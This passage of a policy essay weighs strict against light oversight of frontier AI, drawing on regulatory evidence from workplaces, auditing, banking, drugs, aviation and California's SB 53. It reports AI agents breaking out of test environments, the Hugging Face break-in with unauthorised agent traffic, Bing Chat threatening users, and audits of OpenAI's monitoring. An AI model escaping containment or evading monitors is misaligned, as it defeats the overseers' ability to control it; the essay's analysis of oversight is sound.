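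The rule also ignores who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Suppose the developer would suffer only $1 billion of the $20 billion harm but would pay the whole $0.5 billion for the intervention. Counting only its own losses, its threshold is 200%, so it would not hold back even if the harm were certain. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but loses nothing from delay has the opposite incentive. The total also can't settle how to weigh a patient who waits longer for a new treatment against a bystander who never agreed to the risk. An overseer should list who gains and who loses alongside the total.

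### How intrusive oversight can do harm

The most visible drawback of intrusive oversight is delay. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released models late in these markets, or not at all. Regulation is one possible reason among several. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage work. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

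Oversight can also take up the time of the people it relies on. The engineers who can answer a regulator's questions about a weakness are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing it. If a safety team of 40 spends a quarter of its time preparing documents, the developer loses the work of ten people. Some of that preparation would have been necessary anyway, since a team that can't explain its safeguards to an outsider may not understand them well.

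Giving inspectors access to a model's weights or source code creates a risk of leaks, because each inspector is another target for thieves. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval of frontier models before release, acknowledges this risk and recommends that the regulator secure its own information and vet its own staff.

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $20 million bill is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to struggle with rigorous testing and reporting. They also suggest that approval schemes may work best in industries with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. If they are right, a rule that drives out small developers might make oversight easier while weakening competition.

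Oversight can push work to places the overseer doesn't reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule cuts the risk from regulated work by 25% but pushes 30% of all work to developers who are twice as dangerous as the regulated ones were before the rule. Total risk rises by 12.5%, so *r* is negative. Large training runs are hard to move or conceal because they need enormous amounts of computing power, and Carpenter and Ezell note that computing providers may be able to detect unreported runs. Displacement is a greater danger for work that needs less computing power.

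The last risk is false assurance, where a passed test makes everyone less careful. Carpenter and Ezell recall that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI models similarly concentrate on dangers someone has already imagined. Payment can further weaken the assurance. A California legislator points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

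### How hands-off oversight can do harm

A hands-off approach can still include some oversight. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the agreement is voluntary, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The case for this flexibility is serious because companies know their systems better than regulators do, and detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete.

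The drawback is that companies decide what others learn. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it happened, so other developers could not learn from it. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. If employees follow that advice, even the company's directors may not find out about the dangers.

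Competition discourages voluntary caution. A developer that delays a release for more testing bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone its model might have harmed. It also loses customers if its rivals carry on. A manager who wants to slow down may reasonably conclude that doing so alone would let less careful developers take over the market. A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage, at least within the regulator's territory.

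Hands-off oversight also tends to act late, because a run of successes feels like proof of safety. Casper and colleagues say that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded in 1986. Legislators may then act only after people have died. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and Congress required evidence of safety for new drugs the following year.

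### How much evidence to demand

Casper and colleagues make the best-known argument against waiting for strong evidence. They argue that a regulator that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some dangers, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and much of the field depends on industry money. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited the demand for evidence by calling for more research whenever they faced regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

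They answer by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone this kind. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. They think limited understanding is a reason to adopt these rules, because the rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that these would burden developers far less than substantive limits would. In reply to the objection that the information might lead to stricter rules later, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

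The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because we remember tobacco for warnings that proved right, and a fair comparison would also count the alarms that came to nothing. A stronger objection is that some process rules are burdensome, and even light ones are not always worthwhile. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could greatly affect liability.

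In another invented example, a reporting duty costs $10 million per model. It averts 2% of a $20 billion harm if somebody reads the reports and acts on them, but only 0.1% if nobody does. Under the threshold rule, the duty is worthwhile in the first case if the chance of harm exceeds 2.5%, and in the second if it exceeds 50%.

Casper and colleagues are closer to their supposed opponents than the debate suggests. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complain that the article's proposals are vague and that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to industry. The second complaint is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Bommasani's later report for California also recommends policies that generate evidence.

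Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that governments should not act on speculative estimates of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks), because no past data exist to calibrate such predictions. An insurer can price fire risk because it has records of many thousands of houses, but there are no comparable records for superhuman AI. Putting a guess of 10% into a formula makes it look like a measurement, and a government that acts on it places a definite burden on real people.

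The best reply to the sceptics is that leaving a developer alone also depends on a guess that the probability is below the threshold. An official doesn't need to know whether it is 12% or 40% if the threshold is 1%. The sceptics' argument is strongest when the threshold falls in the middle of the range of informed estimates, as it might for a long pause costing many billions. It is weaker for cheap measures and for dangers that have already occurred. By late 2026, AI agents had repeatedly broken out of test environments, so regulators could estimate the risk of another break-out from experience, but they still could not estimate the risk of human extinction that way.

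### Approval before release

Advocates of approval regulation want to reverse the usual order, so that a developer must prove a model safe before releasing it, and in some versions before training it. *Certified Safe* sets out a detailed scheme based on how American regulators certify aircraft:

- A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission. It describes the model, its security and the abilities it expects the model to gain.
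- While the regulator monitors training, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to check each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may release it.

The main argument for such a scheme is that it gives developers a reason to find and share evidence about their models. A developer knows far more about its model than a regulator does, but it must convince the regulator before it can release the model. Carpenter and Ezell, who are more doubtful about the scheme, agree that requiring approval leads firms to test more than they otherwise would. Requiring permission before training can also prevent harm that occurs before release. Unlike a failed drug, which can sit harmlessly on a shelf, an unreleased model can be stolen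 or can do damage itself, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet. A drug is a particular molecule, while an AI model can change whenever someone retrains it or connects it to new tools. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have statistics on how often it occurs, but AI regulators don't have a complete list of dangers, let alone probabilities for them. Drug trials are also hard to hide, whereas a developer might never record its internal tests.

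How well approval works depends on its tests. If a test flagged half of all models regardless of whether they were dangerous, a flagged model in the earlier example would still have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and each intervention would lose $0.25 billion on average. *Certified Safe* concedes that the difficulty of running reliable experiments is one of the main obstacles, along with developers using models internally without permission. It recommends improving tests now so that approval can work later. Carpenter and Ezell also accept that the necessary conditions may develop. The remaining disagreement is over what to do until then. Advocates of approval fairly point out that developers will meanwhile be releasing models while relying on the same imperfect tests.

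### SB 53 as a way to buy evidence

California has tried a middle course. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. The following year he signed SB 53, which is much lighter. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). It sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the final version removed the attorney general's power to revise key definitions, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

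In their Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to learn from developers' disclosures, which state bodies check, before writing further rules. Its light burden is an advantage, because if the risks turn out to be small, California will have imposed little more than some paperwork.

The checking is the weaker half. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to find out whether they keep them. It argues that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government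 gets enough information about serious incidents.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 should help, but neither requires an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that one creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors and the other makes auditors register from 2029. Developers have some incentive to hire an auditor, because an audit could help their defence if someone sues. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of American rules.

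Evidence is also worth gathering only if it can change a decision. The warning test described earlier was worth about $130 million per model because the regulator could intervene when the test raised a flag. Without that power, the test would have been worth nothing to the regulator. Under SB 53, an alarming report cannot lead directly to a blocked release. It can only have an effect through customers, courts or new legislation, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. AI is developing so quickly that a new law may come a generation of models too late.

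On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that would fill much of this gap. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Supporters of SB 53 can fairly say they intended this sequence, with disclosure first and stricter rules once the evidence justified them. But the announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, so California might have reached the same point without SB 53. A better measure of the law would be how many dangers officials first learned about from its reports, and how soon anyone acted on them.

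## What other industries show about strict and light oversight

The threshold for acting depends on how much of a harm an intervention averts and on what it costs. For frontier AI, both are mostly guesswork. But regulators have overseen factories, banks and drug companies for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to measure what they achieved.

How useful such a measurement is for AI depends on the industry it comes from. Frontier AI has few firms, fast change, rare extreme harms and weak measures of safety. No other industry has all four, so some results apply to AI much better than others.

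### Workplace inspections

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is usually misleading, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. California's safety inspectors avoided this problem by choosing some sites in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but did not. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

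The 95% confidence intervals are wide. Levine and colleagues appear to report them on a logarithmic scale. In ordinary percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for the injury rate and about 8% to 40% for the cost. The inspections probably helped, but perhaps only a little. The study found no sign of harm to jobs, sales, credit ratings or the survival of firms.

Only the inspections in this study were random, though people often call it an experiment. The researchers didn't know the full set of firms the inspected ones came from, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry and region. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the causal evidence as "moderate". It still attributes at least part of the improvement to the inspections, because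 injuries in the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand.

The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often used to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, selection led to 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected sites, and at those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

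Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a larger estimate for an OSHA programme that allocated inspections at random. They find that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer period probably explains part of the gap. Another part may come from how the analyses treat workplaces that were not selected, since OSHA inspected 24% of them within the next three years anyway. At $3,400 per inspection, OSHA paid between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury averted, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

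Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which sites to inspect. Improving its choice of sites may therefore help a regulator at least as much as doubling its inspections.

A regulator would learn very little from choosing at random which frontier developers to inspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers each have 0.4 serious incidents a year, and that inspecting three of them halves their rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% standard, the regulator would need about 118 developer-years of data in each group, which would take 39 years with three developers per group. Detecting an effect as small as California's would take more than a thousand years.

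The regulator could instead hold the lottery inside each company. A large developer might start hundreds of training runs in a year, and an inspector could pick some at random, stage a break-out and time how long the alarm takes. That would provide enough cases to learn from, but staff would probably apply what they learned from one check to the other runs, which would make the checks' effect look smaller than it was.

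### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to report good news. In a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, removed most of that reason. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and for a random half of them they changed four things:

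- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that was high enough to cover honest work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings put 59% of the plants over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the samples.

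The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the reformed plants. Better incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the improvement.

Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of readings between plants. The standard error was 0.099, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.40. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

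The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues plausibly suggest that other plants expected no punishment, so they had little reason to care that their auditors had become honest. When inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

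Reporting became far more honest, but this led to a much smaller improvement in the outcome that mattered, and only where the regulator was likely to use its powers. Better audits alone may therefore not make AI safe.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say for certain which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. The researchers caution that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

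The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely resembles the one in AI, where evaluators usually depend on contracts with the developers they evaluate. Auditors in Gujarat falsified readings even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. California's planned register of AI auditors may be useful, but registration alone is not a good reason to trust an auditor's findings.

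The repeat readings would be harder to copy in AI oversight. A second team could rerun an evaluator's test on the same model, which would expose an evaluator that had invented or softened its results. But if the test misses the danger, both teams will miss it. Gujarat's engineers had an established way to measure smoke and waste water, but there is no comparable method for most severe AI risks.

Random assignment also works best with a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer groups can test a frontier model thoroughly. A small pool may have an advantage, because a firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a dishonest report. Duflo and colleagues consider this but doubt it is enough, given how American financial auditors and credit rating agencies have behaved. The case for paying auditors from a common fund seems to apply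 to AI better than the case for the trial's other reforms.

### Closer supervision of banks

Many proposals for AI resemble bank supervision more than factory inspection. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give supervisors wide discretion only where nothing else would work and where supervision could achieve the goal. It concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions. Much of the best evidence on whether supervision can achieve such goals comes from banking.

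Supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, which makes it hard to tell what their attention achieves. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016; published in the Journal of Finance in 2020) addresses this problem by comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banking groups through twelve regional districts, whose boundaries have barely changed since it was founded. Each district concentrates on its own largest banks, so a bank that ranks fourth in one district gets about twice as many hours of supervision as a bank that ranks tenth in another, even though it may be no bigger.

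One study matched closely supervised banks with similar banks in other districts from 1991 to 2014. The closely supervised banks' share of troubled loans was 0.48 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. There is stronger evidence that their earnings were less volatile, by about 40%. The differences were largest when the industry was doing badly. The closely supervised banks did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

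Other research also suggests that closer supervision reduces risk-taking by banks. Hirtle and colleagues cite studies in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes evidence that banks became less risky after public enforcement actions. But most studies of examiners' toughness found that tougher standards were associated with slower lending or stricter loan requirements, so closer supervision probably has drawbacks in some cases.

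Hirtle and colleagues can't rule out that the top banks in a district differ in some other way, such as facing less competition. They also can't tell which of the supervisors' activities made the difference. All three worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks. This makes confirmation by outsiders more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the study.

Bank failures were also too rare in this study to use as an outcome, so the researchers instead measured troubled loans and volatile earnings, which long experience has linked to failure. An AI overseer can similarly track detection times or successful break-outs, but nobody yet knows how well these predict a catastrophe.

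The comparison leaves out the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier developers, because there were no similar banks elsewhere to match them with. The largest bank left in the closely supervised group had just under $100 billion in assets. Banking also has far more overseers than AI. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and followed hundreds of indicators at each bank every quarter. The study measures the effect of extra attention within that system, so a new AI regulator with a small staff shouldn't expect the same results.

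### A privacy law that thinned out the app market

The best-known evidence that regulation stifles technology comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

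Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new ones is the bigger worry. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, cutting the number of new apps from 100,000 to 50,000 removes about 50 hits along with the failures. Janssen and colleagues built an economic model of the market on this reasoning and estimated that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

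The timing makes it likely that the law caused much of the fall in new apps. But the law applied to the whole European market at once, so other changes in the store during the same months could explain part of the fall. The estimate for consumers is even less certain because it depends on the model. Janssen and colleagues also did not try to measure what people gained in privacy, so their study is strong evidence that the law caused substantial losses, but it cannot show that the law was a mistake.

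An app developer may be one person working in the evenings, for whom a lawyer's bill is reason enough to quit. The same bill would not stop a company that spends billions on training, so a rule limited to such companies would not remove thousands of entrants. The study is more relevant to small firms that build products on top of frontier models. If legislators write a rule so broadly that these firms must comply too, what happened in the app market could happen to them.

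### How strict to be about drugs

Drug regulators have spent decades balancing the risk of approving a useless drug against the risk of rejecting one that works. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked what that limit should be to do the least overall harm to patients. They estimated the harm of each mistake from US data on the death and disability each disease causes.

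For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best figure was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%. The usual standard was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

An invented example shows how the right approval standard depends on the relative harm of rejecting an effective drug and approving a useless one. Suppose that companies test 2,000 drugs, half of which work. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, and an effective one has an 80% chance. The regulator therefore approves 800 effective drugs and 25 useless ones. If it lets useless drugs pass 25% of the time, the same trials result in about 983 effective drugs and 250 useless ones being approved. Patients gain 183 more effective drugs but also get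 225 more useless ones. That is worthwhile if rejecting an effective drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is easy to believe when patients will soon die without treatment.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what a regulator should do, but did not observe what happened when one relaxed its standard. A lenient standard is also safer if companies keep studying a drug after approval, and they often don't. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had completed only 31% of the promised follow-up studies.

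The paper's method carries over to AI, but its numbers do not, because AI regulators have no comparable records of harm. A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it. There is a strong case for leniency with pancreatic cancer drugs because the patients already face a severe disease. With AI, both strictness and leniency may have severe consequences, because a model that speeds up medical research could save many lives but might also help someone make a weapon. An overseer could still follow the paper by varying its strictness by type of release, requiring less evidence for a small update than for a model with dangerous new abilities.

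### Boeing and the limits of delegation

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

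A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that this arrangement had a serious conflict of interest. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

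In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments and to separate groups of officials, so few people could understand the whole system. Something similar happened inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

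The official inquiries did not agree that delegation was the root cause. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a sensible part of it, though it recommended improvements. Congress kept delegation but passed a law that December giving the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf.

The case of this plane shows one way delegation can fail, but not how often it does, so it is too little evidence to judge delegation as a whole. The FAA delegated work on many other aircraft during decades in which flying became much safer, and certifications that go well do not lead to inquiries.

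That failure could easily happen in AI, where the developer's own staff know the most about a model and work under pressure to release it before a rival does. A regulator may have to delegate some of the testing to them. The 737 MAX case suggests that at least one official should see all the results, and that employees who report bad news to the regulator should not depend on their managers for promotion. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful late in development, and an AI developer can likewise change a model after most of the tests are over.

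### Credit Suisse and the limits of supervision

Credit Suisse had plenty of oversight. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for action. FINMA rated 113 of the problems behind them as high or critical risks. It also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 onwards. In March 2023, after years of scandals and a rush of withdrawals, the authorities arranged an emergency takeover by the bank's rival UBS.

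FINMA said it had reached the limits of its legal powers and asked for new ones, including the power to fine banks and to hold named managers responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry published its findings a year later. It mainly blamed the bank's leaders, but it also judged FINMA's supervision partly ineffective. It criticised FINMA's 2017 decision to give the bank relief from capital rules, which made the bank's finances look stronger than they were.

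These explanations call for different remedies. If FINMA lacked powers, Parliament should grant them, but if it was reluctant to use the powers it had, it might not use new ones either. The evidence partly supports both explanations, since FINMA couldn't impose fines but nobody forced it to grant the relief.

FINMA's supervision may still have helped, since without it the bank might have failed sooner or in a more disorderly way. But the case shows that the number of inspections and findings is a poor measure of whether an overseer is getting results. An AI regulator could issue hundreds of demands to a developer that replies to each one and changes nothing. A more useful record would track how many serious problems the developer fixed, how long it took, and what the regulator did when the developer missed a deadline.

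### Why no general rule follows

| Study or case | Intervention | Benefit | Cost | Fit with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Random workplace inspections | 9.4% fewer injuries | No harm to firms detected | Poor: many sites and common harms |
| Johnson and colleagues | Federal inspections, some by lottery | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years | About $3,400 per inspection | Poor, though better targeting should also help in AI |
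| Duflo and colleagues | Independent assignment, payment and checking of auditors | 80% fewer false reports; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | About $1,300 per plant | Good on conflicts of interest, poor on measurement |
| Hirtle and colleagues | About twice the hours of bank supervision | Steadier earnings, fewer troubled loans | No slower growth detected | Moderate: failures are rare, but warning signs are well understood |
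| Janssen and colleagues | EU privacy law | Not measured | A third of apps left; new apps halved | Poor for frontier developers, better for small firms |
| Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat | Approval standards that vary by disease | Less expected harm to patients (calculated) | More useless drugs approved for deadly diseases | Good for the method, poor for the numbers |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Certification work delegated to the manufacturer | Use of the manufacturer's expertise | A fatal flaw missed | Good as a warning; gives no failure rate |
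| Credit Suisse | Years of intensive supervision | Unknown | Collapse not prevented | Good as a warning; gives no failure rate |

Advocates of more oversight could cite the inspections and the bank study, and opponents could cite the apps and Credit Suisse. Both would be relying partly on what the researchers chose to measure. Janssen and colleagues measured costs but not privacy, and the bank study did not estimate the cost of the supervisors' time.

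"More oversight" also means something different in each case. California's inspectors visited more workplaces. In Gujarat, every plant in the trial already had to have an audit, and the reform worked by changing the auditors' incentives. Credit Suisse failed despite a great deal of attention. The amount of oversight alone therefore doesn't explain the results.

The claim that oversight stifles industry also fits only some of the evidence. The privacy law put a fixed burden on a huge number of small developers, and many of them gave up. However, safety inspections had no detectable effect on sales or employment, and closely supervised banks grew as fast as the others. Small costs could have gone undetected, but these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that oversight ruins businesses.

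The studies are more useful as a check on optimistic assumptions. The first threshold example assumes that the release condition averts 25% of the harm. If it averted only 9%, as the OSHA inspections did, the threshold would rise from 10% to about 28%. Advocates who expect an AI audit to do much better than that, and critics who expect it to do nothing, should be able to explain why.

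## Checking that the overseer has access, independence and power to act

Before crediting an overseer with averting a quarter of a harm, or even a tenth, it is worth checking that it could carry a serious problem all the way from discovery to correction. Five questions follow that route in order:

1. Can the overseer see the relevant facts?
2. Can it understand them?
3. Can it report them without paying a price?
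4. Can it compel a response?
5. Can it do all of this before the harm occurs?

Public debate concentrates on access, but access is often not the weakest point.

### What one weak step costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer has an 80% chance of seeing a serious problem, a 70% chance of recognising it, an 80% chance of escalating it to someone with authority, and a 50% chance of getting that person to act in time. (The last figure combines the fourth and fifth questions.) The chance of correcting the problem is:

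0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.224

No single step looks hopeless, yet more than three problems in four go uncorrected.

| Improvement | Chance of correction |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Perfect access | 28% |
| Timely action raised to 80% | 36% |
| Both | 45% |
| Every step raised to 95% | 81% |

Improving a step multiplies the result by the new figure divided by the old one. Raising access from 80% to its maximum of 100% multiplies the result by only 1.25, while raising timely action from 50% to 80% multiplies it by 1.6. If the overseer saw only 20% of problems, access would be the obvious place to start, because perfect access would multiply the result by five.

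Problems that are easy to see are usually also easier to recognise and fix, but the multiplication assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with chances of 100%, 90%, 100% and 70% at the four steps, and half are hard, with chances of 60%, 50%, 60% and 30%. The averages are the same as before, but the overseer now corrects 63% of the easy problems and 5% of the hard ones, or 34% overall. An overseer can therefore have a better overall record while failing on nearly all the hard problems, which are likely to include anything that someone has tried to hide.

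The figure for perfect access also assumes that the other steps don't change. If the extra material overwhelms the overseer's staff and recognition falls from 70% to 55%, the result returns to 22%.

### Seeing the facts and understanding them

An overseer has good access if it can find things that the developer did not plan to show it. The best evidence is a record of what the overseer asked for, what it received, and what the developer refused and why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Developers would grant requests by default and explain any refusal. Access is merely formal if the developer selects the documents the overseer reads and the staff it interviews.

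METR and Redwood Research had partial access when they went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues recount that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. But they could ask how OpenAI had compiled its datasets, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI also let them return twice, which extended the visit from two days to six.

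Access is of little use to an overseer that cannot tell what matters. The OpenAI engineers had full access but took two months to grasp the significance of their agents' unauthorised traffic. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

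Having enough specialists in each subject and a history of finding faults that the developer missed would be sufficient evidence of an overseer's understanding. A committee of eminent people who receive a slide presentation every quarter provides only formal oversight. Specialists are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that the organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI employed only a few hundred people full-time. An overseer could subcontract some of the work, provided one lead assessor sees all the results.

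### Reporting without paying a price

An assessor that delivers an unwelcome report can lose its contract, lose access to future models or be sued. It is therefore important to know who can dismiss the assessor, who pays it and who makes the final decision on publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on.

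The terms for publishing AI assessments vary a lot, even for the same assessor. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose but, according to Charnock and colleagues, had no veto over the report itself. METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring last summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so.

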